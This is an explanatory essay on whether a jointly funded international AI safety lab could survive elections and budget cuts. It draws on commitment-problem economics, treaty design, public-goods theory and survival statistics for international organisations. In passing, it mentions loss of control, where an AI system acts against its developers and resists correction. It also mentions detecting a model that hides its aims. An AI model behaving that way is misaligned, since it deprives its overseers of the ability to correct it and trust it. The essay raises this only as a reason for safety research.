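# Would an international AI safety lab survive changes in government and budget cuts?

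## What an international AI safety lab would be and what could end it

An international AI safety lab would be a research body that several states fund together to study and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and make it safer. Governments and researchers have proposed such a lab in several forms, but none existed in early December 2026. Its founders will not stay in office, so the lab would need money every year, perhaps for decades, from ministers and legislators who had no part in creating it. Some of them may think the lab is a mistake, and others may be short of money.

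The lab's work would centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. People worry that these models could be misused, for instance to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They also worry about loss of control, where a system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. In late November 2026, staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to warn Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI might improve faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they said they were "highly uncertain". Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reprints the exchange.

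### What the lab would do and what it would need

The lab's researchers would look for ways to make models behave as intended and to detect when they do not. They would also test models by setting tasks that reveal dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software without help, and by attacking the models' safeguards as a criminal would. They would develop common methods so that tests in Singapore and Oslo measure the same thing and one government can rely on another's results.

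All this takes skilled people, whom AI companies are also trying to hire, and computing power, because thousands of test runs on a large model tie up expensive chips that age within a few years. Members can pay for both. Access to the models is harder to get, since a company may refuse it and the company's own government may object. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the UK institute tested them, on the stated ground that the companies are American. A joint lab could face the same obstacle if the United States were not a member, or after a presidential election even if it were. Companies also set their own limits. Byrne, who was questioning Burnham, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence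 in an outside evaluator's account of how the company uses AI.

A safety lab would differ from an inspectorate, which checks whether companies or states obey rules and so needs rules, a right of entry and somebody to act on what it finds. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Researchers at a safety lab could find that a model is dangerous and publish the result, but they could not forbid its release. They also would not train their own frontier models, which would require computing on the scale of the largest companies and make the lab a far bigger item in every member's budget.

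These differences probably affect how long a body lasts. Inspectors antagonize the people they inspect, and a giant construction project attracts attention from anyone looking for savings. A safety lab would be cheaper and less threatening, which should help it last, though fewer people might notice if it gradually declined.

### Where matters stood in early December 2026

The closest governments have come to a common position is an appeal that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 names from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc,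 2026) reported a total of 21 countries plus the Commission a day after the launch. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not joined by then. The text stayed open for endorsement, so the total may have risen since.

The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has scientific capacity and "trusted evaluation". They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

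Signing required no money from the leaders, and exploring an institution is a modest commitment. The institution in that last request is closer to an inspectorate or a standing conference than to a lab. A lab would fit better under the request for scientific capacity in every region, but the leaders name no body to supply that capacity.

In November, France joined five backers of the September call in signing a new declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the six states that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It includes the September call among the earlier efforts that helped prepare for it. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publication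 of their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a public repository that might hold testing tools and results. These commitments cover much of the "common methods" part of a lab's work, which is also the part that can most easily be done without a building and a payroll.

Norway has continued to work on AI safety. It will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 12 November its digital minister also signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which says the two countries intend to share good practice in testing.

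The UK has chosen a route of its own through the G20, the forum of major economies, to which all six of September's absentees belong. It takes over the presidency from the United States after a summit in Miami in December 2026. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI built on four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in;
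- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. The UK's first task in the G20 is to secure agreement on technical standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. The summary also describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreement inside the British government. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also says success depends on US and Chinese support.

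No government appears to have offered money or a site for a joint lab. Neither the British G20 announcement nor the statement with Norway contains such an offer. Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which he is opening to other countries. This would give them some of what a joint lab could, and sooner. But the British government alone funds the institute and can change its orders. The institute has survived two changes of prime minister (Burnham credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it), but other countries would have no vote if a later prime minister wanted to change it. It is also unclear how much money backs the offer, because the Prime Minister's Office gives a single figure of £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

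### How states join and pay

A state usually joins an international organisation by treaty. Ministers or diplomats first sign the text to show that their government intends to join. The state then ratifies it, formally accepting the obligations, which in many democracies requires a vote in parliament. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it. This can take years, and an election may happen in the meantime. Most such treaties have an exit clause, which sets out when a member may leave, how much notice it must give and what it still owes. The lab would also need an agreement with its host state, the country where it is located.

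Governments can also cooperate without any of this. The UK and Norway wrote in their joint statement that it creates no rights or obligations and that the work depends on available resources. The statement cites a partnership that Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, agreed with Støre in December 2024, so this kind of cooperation can continue under a new prime minister, at least one from the same party. But a later minister could also end it without formally withdrawing, just by no longer taking part.

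Ratifying a treaty may commit a state to pay, but its legislature still has to appropriate the money, usually once a year. If the legislature appropriates too little, the state falls into debt to the organisation but remains a member in good legal standing, at least for a time.

Each member state must pay an assessed contribution, set by a formula that is often based on national income. If the lab had an annual budget of €200 million and one member had 15 percent of the members' combined income, that member would owe €30 million a year. Members may also make voluntary contributions, which they can raise, cut or stop at will. In-kind contributions consist of equipment, staff or computing time instead of cash.

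In-kind support deserves some suspicion when the donor sets the price. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the UK is putting £100 million into a new lab, and that the two companies are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access. On paper, the companies could supply two thirds of the total. But credits do not pay salaries, their value depends on what the companies charge, and a lab that relied on them would be testing the companies that support it. Such support may well be worth having for a lab that needs access to models anyway, but it is a poor substitute for a budget.

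### Two shocks

A change of government and a spending cut can look alike from inside the lab because both reduce its income, but the reasons differ. A new government may want to leave the lab or change its purpose even though it could easily afford the fee. In a budget crisis, every member may still approve of the lab but pay less because its finance ministry is cutting everything. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the government would pay if it had the money.

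These shocks need different remedies. A long notice period delays a government that wants to leave, but it doesn't provide money to one that wants to stay. A reserve fund can keep the lab running through a year of low funding, though it does little about a member that intends to change the lab's purpose. In practice the shocks also overlap, since a hostile government can leave the lab out of its next budget and blame the deficit instead of formally withdrawing.

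Having many members protects a lab better against elections than against recessions. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has ten equal members, and each has a one-in-ten chance over some period of electing a government that pulls out. If the elections are independent, the chance that at least one member leaves is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, but the chance that five or more leave is only roughly one in 600. A recession, by contrast, can strain most members' budgets in the same year. The calculation also overstates the protection against elections, because political moods cross borders and real members are not equal. Losing the host or one large contributor could matter more than losing several small states.

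### Four bad ends

To survive, a lab has to stay open, have enough money to do its work and keep its original purpose. The most obvious failure is closure, when the members dissolve the lab. Closures are also the easiest failures to count, but judging the durability of institutions by closures alone misses those that stay open without enough money or abandon their original purpose.

Losing members is less final because the lab carries on with fewer contributors, and the damage depends on who leaves. Losing a small contributor might have little effect. If the United States joined and then left, the lab could lose a large share of its income and perhaps its access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

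A zombie organisation exists in law but does little or none of its work. Spending cuts can easily turn a lab into one, because a shrinking budget tends to go first to unavoidable expenses, such as rent, a director and the annual meeting of members, and only then to computing and new staff. An AI lab could reach this state sooner than most scientific bodies. The Paris signatories want evaluation methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", and a lab with a frozen budget would soon be running old tests on old models. The same could happen to a well-funded lab that lost access to frontier models.

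Redirection is more likely to follow a change of government. The lab stays open and may even grow, but governments change its purpose, its leadership or its freedom to publish. Researchers who came to study loss of control might end up working on cyber defence or certifying members' own AI products for export. This can happen without a formal amendment. The Paris signatories agreed to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, because a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers. But a government that dislikes a finding could press for a broader definition of "sensitive".

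## Why governments struggle to bind their successors

Ministers who set up an AI safety lab can fund it in this year's budget and promise more money for later years, but they cannot make a later cabinet or parliament keep that promise. This is called a commitment problem. It arises even when later ministers share the founders' goals, and elections make it worse.

### Promises that stop suiting the people who must keep them

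In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined a government whose goals never change and which knows exactly what its policies do. It always picks the policy that is best from then on. This turns out badly because people act on the policies they expect, and a government that chooses after they have acted ignores that effect. Patents are one of their examples. Inventors work because they expect a patent. Once the invention exists, the public would gain most if everyone could use it freely, so this government would refuse the patent. Few inventors would bother if they expected this.

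In the two-period version of the argument, people make a choice x₁ in the first period, expecting the government to follow some policy π₂ in the second. The best plan considers both the effects of π₂ in the second period and how expecting π₂ affects x₁. But by the second period x₁ is fixed, so a government that decides afresh ignores the effect of expectations on x₁. Deciding afresh gives the best result only if expectations of π₂ don't affect x₁, or if changing x₁ wouldn't affect the outcome.

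For an AI lab, the early decision x₁ could be a researcher's choice to leave a company job, or a state's choice to close its own testing programme and rely on the joint one. Both depend on whether the money will continue. Once the researcher has moved, even a far-sighted finance minister looking for savings has no reason to count the promise of funding's role in that move. Kydland and Prescott write that no mechanism induces later policymakers to consider how expectations of their choices shaped earlier decisions. They add that a change of administration alters expectations at once. A lab might therefore lose recruits merely because an election looks close.

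Real elections also change a government's goals. The political scientist Terry Moe built a theory of public agencies on this risk, which he calls political uncertainty. A winning group can design an agency as it likes but "does not own what it creates" (Moe, quoted in de Figueiredo 2001, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*), so later winners may legally wreck it. Founders therefore insulate the agency by writing its mandate in detail, staffing it with professionals who guard their autonomy, limiting political oversight and giving the courts a larger role.

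Rules that insulate an agency from its opponents also stop its founders from steering it. Opponents also have a say in the agency's design, and they press for procedures that let them delay and appeal against its decisions, according to Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, a set of student notes on a 1989 chapter by Moe. An AI lab whose founders had to win over sceptics might start with a rule that any company can contest a finding before publication.

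How well insulation works depends on the constitution. In the United States, opponents can block a new law at many points, so even a weak coalition can protect an existing agency. The agency "can live forever as long as no new legislation is passed", according to Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* (2005). But Congress does sometimes pass such legislation. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* notes that the State Department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999.

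Parliamentary systems offer less protection, because a new majority can usually repeal what the last one passed. Norway, Canada and the Netherlands, which all backed the September call, have such systems, as does Sweden. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every agency in Sweden's executive administration from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganize agencies to undo the protections their predecessors gave them.

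Even in the United States, an agency's funding is harder to protect than its legal existence. An agency can continue to exist without a new law, but it needs an appropriation every year. Its supporters have to win approval each time, and the many opportunities to block legislation that protect its statute can also be used to hold up its budget. This is one way an agency can become a zombie organisation.

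De Figueiredo doubts that uncertain elections are as destructive as Moe's account implies. In his model, two parties compete for power repeatedly, and each may spare the other's programmes as long as the other does the same. This truce can hold if the gains from it are large enough, and greater electoral uncertainty makes it possible in more cases, probably because a party sure of staying in power has little to fear from retaliation. He illustrates the model with American radio regulation and tariff policy, but these examples fall well short of a test. Still, the model suggests that support from both main parties may protect a lab better than clever drafting.

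### Treaties as a lock

If a government makes a commitment by treaty, its successor also has to deal with foreign governments. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), Andrew Moravcsik asks why any government would create an international court that could overrule it. He argues that a government accepts the loss of control, the "sovereignty cost", when it is smaller than the benefit of constraining future governments it fears.

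The negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950 fit this account. New democracies, which had reason to fear a return of dictatorship, pushed hardest for binding enforcement. Long-established democracies supported declarations but opposed binding themselves, which put them on the same side as dictatorships.

This is discouraging for an AI lab, because stable, rich democracies would probably provide most of the funding and have the least general need to bind themselves. But a government could be confident that its democracy will last and still worry about its successor's AI policy. De Figueiredo finds that when elections are fairly predictable, only the side likely to lose insulates its programmes from later governments. The government most eager for a binding lab treaty may therefore be one about to leave office, perhaps before its parliament can ratify the treaty.

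The Convention also lets individuals take their own government to court in Strasbourg, and governments generally comply with the rulings. Individuals would have no similar right to sue over an unpaid contribution to a lab. A treaty would at least make a missed payment visible, and Moravcsik expects visible breaches to stir opposition at home and sometimes abroad. Such opposition is plausible when a government starts jailing its critics, but less so when it falls behind on its share of a lab's computing costs.

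### Safety research as a public good

Even a government that is glad the lab exists may prefer that others pay for it. Published safety research is close to what economists call a public good, because one state's use of it leaves no less for the others and nobody can stop a state that didn't pay from using it. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called AI safety a public good and proposed independent research funds that would eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. Such funds are hard to fill partly because states can use the research without contributing.

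A state can tax people who would rather not pay, but no world government can tax states. An international arrangement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must find it in their own interest to comply. The economist Scott Barrett describes the consequences in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The campaign against smallpox shows how strongly governments can be tempted to let others pay. Outside aid of about $100 million helped to end the disease and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year, a return of 459 to 1 over time. Yet governments had made only about a third of that aid compulsory, and Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly".

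Some public goods depend only on the single best effort. American researchers developed the polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. Other public goods depend on the weakest link. A disease, for example, is not eradicated while it survives in a single country. Goods such as lower greenhouse gas emissions fall in between, because they depend on the sum of everyone's efforts.

Safety research is mostly a best-effort good. Once one team finds a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its aims, nobody needs to find it again. But several teams trying different ideas are more likely to succeed than one, and they can check each other's results. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses such "better-shot" goods, where the best effort counts most but lesser ones still help.

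An international lab could produce safety research without getting every developer to apply it. Safety would still depend on the least careful developer, even though the research does not depend on the weakest contributor. A developer that ignores a known safeguard can cause harm far beyond its own country, and Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation alone may fail for this reason.

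The lab could therefore lose several members and still produce useful work. But each member can see this and conclude that the others will manage without it. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, notes that states tend to undersupply even goods that one of them could profitably supply alone, because leaders would rather let another country that can afford it pay.

If one country's benefit from a project exceeds the whole cost, Barrett expects somebody to supply it, possibly that country alone. If only the combined benefits exceed the cost, states have to pool their money, as they did for the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion reactor ITER. Ho and colleagues compare their proposed AI Safety Project with these two, but the comparison is weak on cost because a rich state could pay for a €200 million lab by itself, and the UK already funds its own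 institute.

The better argument for sharing is that some things are hard for one state to produce alone, however much it spends, such as test results that rivals believe. A group of governments might also be more successful at getting companies to give access to their models. Ho and colleagues foresee getting access as one of two main difficulties. The other is that a joint project might draw safety researchers away from the frontier companies, where they could be more useful. Members would then be paying partly to move research from one place to another.

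Members could threaten to punish anyone who left. Barrett points out that such a threat must be both credible and severe enough to deter, and that these requirements conflict when the punishment is to supply less of the shared good. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the other countries went ahead without it. The lab's members would likewise be unlikely to halt research they needed because one state had stopped paying. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did better by restricting trade with states that stayed out and compensating poorer members for their costs. A research lab has no obvious equivalent of the trade restrictions.

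### When a member stays

A simple condition brings these incentives together. A member stays as long as

B + R + E ≥ C

with all four terms measured over the same period:

- B is the research benefit the member would lose by leaving.
- R is the money and jobs the lab returns to it.
- E is the cost of leaving.
- C is its contribution.

B is smaller than it first appears, because it leaves out whatever the member would still receive for free after leaving. Suppose the member in the earlier example, which pays €30 million a year, or 15 percent of the budget, values the lab's research at €100 million a year. If it leaves and the lab's output falls by 15 percent, it loses research worth €15 million a year but keeps the other €85 million, because the lab publishes everything. If the remaining members replace its contribution, it loses nothing. With B at €15 million and R at, say, €8 million, the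 member stays only if leaving would cost it at least €7 million a year.

B is so low because the lab publishes its findings openly. If it shared them only with members, B would be the full €100 million and leaving would make little sense. But secrecy would defeat much of the lab's purpose, since outsiders without the research could build an unsafe model that harms members too. A better compromise would be to publish the methods and reserve other benefits for members, such as early briefings, places for visiting staff and a vote on the research programme. The lab would have to keep some details of broken safeguards confidential anyway, and it could share those with members only.

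A treaty mainly affects E. If the exit clause requires two years' notice, our member still owes €60 million after announcing its departure and saves nothing until the third year. Leaving may also annoy governments whose help it needs on other matters.

Contracts can raise E as well. American law prevents governments from passing laws that their successors cannot repeal, but the legal scholar Christopher Serkin describes how governments, especially local ones, bind their successors through contracts and property transfers instead. An AI lab could sign a long lease or a computing contract with a cancellation fee, and make departing members pay their share. If the contract goes to a member's own companies, it also raises R and gives those companies a reason to lobby for the lab. But chips become outdated quickly, so a ten-year computing contract might protect the supplier more than the research.

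Hosting raises both R and E, but mostly for the host state, which gets the salaries and prestige and would be left with an empty building if the lab closed. Other members mainly see money going abroad. Several smaller sites would spread the benefits but cost more to run. Barrett thinks that sunk costs, which states cannot recover, help hold the European Union together. A safety lab would have few of these, because its researchers can find other jobs and its computers will soon need replacing whether or not any member leaves.

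Both shocks that worry the lab's founders fit the condition, because the government in office sets the value of each term. A new government that thinks AI risk is exaggerated may set B close to zero. In a budget crisis, B stays the same, but money is scarce, so the finance ministry may treat a €30 million contribution as if it cost €45 million.

The condition covers members leaving but not underpaying. A member that stays and pays half its share avoids most of E. Founders who make leaving harder without making membership more valuable could therefore keep every member and still run out of money.

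### How small yearly risks compound

A lab that seems unlikely to close this year may still be unlikely to last for the length of a researcher's career. The hazard rate, h, is the chance that an organisation operating at the start of a year closes during that year. If h stays the same every year, the chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)ᵗ.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 20 years |
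|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |

For the lab to have a 90 percent chance of lasting twenty years, its risk of closing would have to be only about half a percent each year, including the risk from elections and budget cuts.

These figures cover only closure. If the lab also faced a separate 5 percent risk each year of being redirected, its chance of still being open and serving its purpose would fall to about 36 percent after ten years instead of twenty.

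The formula is crude because real risks cluster around elections and budget rounds. Measured death rates are also a better guide than an invented 5 percent. For a given average hazard, uncertainty about h raises the estimated chance of survival. Suppose the lab is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 1 percent hazard, or fragile, with a 9 percent hazard. The average is 5 percent, but the chance of lasting twenty years is about 48 percent, compared with 36 percent if the hazard were known to be 5 percent. Most of that 48 percent comes from the possibility that the lab is sturdy.

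### The case against binding successors

Voters sometimes elect a government to undo what the last one did. A binding commitment that prevents this shifts power from current voters to past ones. Serkin raises this concern about public contracts, and Moravcsik accepts that established democracies can have a democratically legitimate reason to refuse binding international enforcement. Moe adds that political institutions often serve the winners who create them, while the losers must accept the result.

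This objection is weaker against a lab than against a court, because a lab cannot strike down laws, it costs very little compared with a national budget, and a member can leave after giving notice. The objection would be stronger if the founders made the penalties for leaving so heavy that members had little real choice but to stay.

A bigger worry is that the founders might be wrong. If governments had set up a lab in 2016, they might well have written its programme around systems that learn to play games. Kydland and Prescott argue for rules by assuming that everyone agrees on the goal and understands what policies do, and nobody understands AI safety that well. But they also note that a plan can depend on what people observe along the way, so a firm commitment can still allow for new evidence.

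Members could set review dates for the lab. For example, they could guarantee five years of funding and then decide, based on the evidence, what the lab should do next. Researchers could plan around those five years, and a new government would get its say within roughly one electoral term.

Reviews also put the lab at risk. If it had an 80 percent chance of passing each five-year review, its chance of passing four in a row would be only 41 percent. The risk depends heavily on what happens if members cannot agree. Barrett notes that World Health Organization regulations bind every member that does not explicitly reject them, whereas states normally have to opt in to a treaty. The lab would be safer if it continued unless members voted to close it, rather than closing unless they voted to renew it. Members would have the same formal right to end it under either rule.

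Members could also use reviews to redirect the lab. To make this harder, the founders might let a simple majority of members change the research programme but require a larger majority to change the lab's purpose or restrict publication. Members who wanted a different kind of lab could still get one, but they would have to persuade more governments, so a change of government in one country would probably not be enough.

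## How long international organisations and agencies last

An assumed 5 percent chance of ending each year is too high for most international organisations. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had ended.

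Of the 218 organisations that ended, 47 did so within ten years of their founding and about half within twenty. That is about 8 percent of all 561 organisations lost in their first decade and 20 percent in their first two. A steady loss of about 1.1 percent a year would produce the same twenty-year total. The true rate is slightly higher, because organisations founded after 1995 had not yet existed for twenty years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting twenty years, a lab would need about half the typical new organisation's risk of ending in that time.

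Nearly half of these deaths were not a complete end, because states replaced 61 of the organisations with a successor and merged 40 into other bodies. States formally dissolved another 58, and 48 fell out of use. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, leave replacements and mergers out. They count 136 deaths among 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014, or about 0.7 percent of organisations in an average year. At that rate, 87 percent would last twenty years.

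The risk of an organisation ending also varies widely between decades. By Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count, 29 percent of existing organisations ended in the 1940s, 5 percent in the 1980s and 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Founders who based their estimate on a decade like the 1980s would underestimate the risk.

### How researchers estimate the risk

The average age at death is a misleading measure of how long organisations last because it leaves out those still alive. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data that average is 23, but some of the surviving organisations date from the nineteenth century. Survival analysis includes the survivors by counting each organisation for every year in which it could have died. Researchers treat an organisation that is still open when the data end as "censored", meaning they know it lasted at least that long but not how much longer it will last.

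Most of the studies below use a version called the Cox model, which gives the hazard at age t as

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at that age, x is some trait of the organisation and β is the estimated effect of that trait. Suppose x is 1 for scientific bodies and 0 for others. If β is −0.5, being scientific multiplies the hazard by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, which makes it 39 percent lower at every age. The model assumes that this ratio stays the same as organisations grow older, which researchers have to check because it is false for some traits.

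### What the organisation works on

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimates that the risk of ending at any given time is about 40 percent lower for technical and scientific organisations than for economic ones. The gap widens to 53 percent if organisations that merge or have a successor are counted as surviving, because states often reorganise technical work instead of abandoning it.

The First World War is a cruder test. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the war or its long aftermath, including only two of the 19 technical ones. Survivors include the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, founded in 1875. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that technical bodies last because they do useful work with little at stake politically.

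That is a poor description of frontier AI. A closer parallel may be the conference that standardized railway equipment across Europe from 1882. Its work seemed technical until armies needed to move by train, which gave it military importance. It formally survived the First World War, but Germany and France struggled for control of it, and it was practically deadlocked after 1914. It dissolved in 1938.

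Security organisations have the highest hazard that can be established from the data. If an organisation replaced by a successor is counted as surviving, their hazard is nearly four times that of technical bodies. An AI safety lab could belong to either group, because developing common test methods resembles the work of the Bureau of Weights and Measures, while finding out whether a model can break into a bank's computers is closer to security work. Founders might improve the lab's chances of survival by limiting it to test methods, though some members would be paying mainly for the security work.

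Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas obtain almost the same estimate for technical bodies. However, they use Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's classification of organisations, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

### Size and age

Organisations with more members are less likely to die. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's main model, each additional member is associated with a risk of death about 3 percent lower at any given time, which compounds to 27 percent for ten more members. But membership was counted when an organisation died, or in 2015 if it still existed. Failing organisations lose members before they close and successful ones attract more, so the relationship probably exists partly because an organisation's success affects its size.

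When members are counted earlier, the evidence that larger organisations last longer is mixed. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, counted members in every year and found no clear effect on survival. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used the previous year's membership and found that larger organisations were more likely to survive.

The evidence on whether to admit every state is mixed and offers little guidance for a lab of twenty willing states. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni writes that open organisations outlast restricted ones, and the raw numbers from the First World War fit that claim. Four of 24 open organisations died, compared with 12 of 23 restricted ones. Yet the main regression, which also accounts for region and size, shows a lower hazard for restricted organisations. Most open organisations are also global, so the model may not separate the effects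 of the two traits well.

Age has a clearer effect on survival. Organisations are most vulnerable in their first three decades, and the risk levels off after about fifty years. For example, a secretariat set up in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs still had only nine members when war broke out. Travel became difficult, funding fell, and its work soon stopped, though other organisations eventually took it up. An AI lab would go through its first elections and budget crises while it was similarly vulnerable.

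### Staff and rules

Debre and Dijkstra studied fewer organisations in more detail. Their sample of 150 represented different regions and fields and deliberately included prominent bodies such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 89 were still operating and 36 had died. States had replaced another 16 and folded nine into other organisations.

The number of staff was the strongest predictor of whether an organisation survived. Organisations with more than 50 permanent employees had a hazard of death 77 to 90 percent lower than smaller ones, depending on the model. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that staff can help an organisation survive by brokering compromises between members, finding new tasks when old ones disappear, and looking for other donors. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, for example, the agency lobbied other governments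 to give more.

A lab with an annual budget of €200 million would easily employ more than 50 people. But the estimate is less reliable because Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. They classed an organisation as small if descriptions of it gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some obscure failed organisations may count as small because they left few records. They also checked old yearbooks and found that few organisations crossed the 50-person line during their lives, which makes the result more credible but doesn't supply the missing numbers.

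Only four large organisations in the sample closed. Massive upheavals ended three of them: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. The fourth was the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, a body for cooperation on computing. It closed without a war, because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, was competing with it. Its field was the closest of the four to AI, but one case proves little.

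Debre and Dijkstra expected organisations to last longer if their treaties allowed withdrawal, could be amended or left the mandate vague, but none of these features had a statistically significant effect on organisational death. The estimates suggest that vaguer mandates may help organisations last, which would count against trying to protect a lab by defining its purpose in detail, but they are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Only about a quarter of the organisations lacked a withdrawal or amendment clause, so there was little variation to study. The result does not mean that all withdrawal clauses work equally well.

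International organisations that decided by majority vote were more likely to die than consensus-based ones in their early years, but less likely after an estimated 12 or 13 years. Debre and Dijkstra suggest this may be because voting coalitions take time to settle. If so, a lab that let a majority change its research programme could face its worst disputes while it was still new.

Organisations with stronger formal powers, such as ways to settle disputes between members, were about 80 percent less likely to be replaced, while disagreement among members made replacement more likely. Staff numbers had no clear effect on replacement, so a large staff may prevent members from closing a lab but not from replacing it with another one.

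### When a member leaves

States rarely withdraw from international organisations. In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, at least one member announced its departure in about 1.4 percent of organisation-years. At that rate, a lab would have roughly a one-in-four chance of receiving such an announcement within twenty years. The departing state later rejoined in 40 percent of cases.

The researchers found no statistically significant rise in an organisation's risk of death after an average exit, or when several states left together. This is only weak reassurance, because their central estimate is that the risk rises by 58 percent in the following year, and the data are compatible with anything from a 61 percent fall to a sixfold rise. Deaths and withdrawals are both rare, and few organisations died soon after a withdrawal.

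The loss of a founding member looks more serious, with the hazard of an organisation ending about five times higher in the following year. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that founders provide legitimacy and a sense of purpose, but they acknowledge that the exits in their examples may have been a symptom of decline. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, did not join its renewed agreement in 1982. New technology had already reduced demand for tin by then. In 1985 the council could no longer hold up the price, and it ended in 1990.

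Nearly every member of a new AI lab would be a founder, so the lab could not use the finding to identify which departures would threaten it. The fivefold figure also might not apply to a minor founder.

Most surprisingly, Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that organisations are less likely to die after an economically powerful state leaves. They define such states as those in the top fifth by economic output, or among an organisation's three largest members. The coefficient is −37, which would reduce the hazard of death to practically zero.

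A number that extreme usually means that there were no deaths in the relevant cases. There were only 100 withdrawals by powerful states, and apparently no organisation died in the year after one. At the usual rate of 0.7 percent a year, even 100 organisation-years would produce fewer than one death on average, so finding none is not good evidence that losing a powerful member helps an organisation survive.

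Over a longer follow-up, five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member died. That is about 10 percent, compared with 26 percent of all organisations in the data. This comparison overstates their durability, because organisations that collapsed early had less time in which to lose a powerful member.

The five organisations that ceased to exist include three commodity organisations and the informatics bureau. The bureau, which was the body most like an AI lab, had a large staff but closed after losing a powerful member. This doesn't show that the departure caused the closure, but it suggests that staff numbers alone are not a reliable guide to survival.

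The record of American exits is similar. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that the United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and that none of the 12 ceased to exist. However, they also list the Tin Council as an organisation that ceased to exist after the United States left. The United States later rejoined six of the 12.

The United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) for good in 1996, and UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany decided to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised substantial extra money. The survival statistics count UNIDO as a survivor but don't show these cuts.

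Its experience suggests that the remaining members' response matters a great deal. The researchers also found that withdrawals followed by a return were associated with a lower risk of the organisation's death, and withdrawals without a return with a somewhat higher risk. Some of this difference is automatic, however, because a state can only return to an organisation that still exists.

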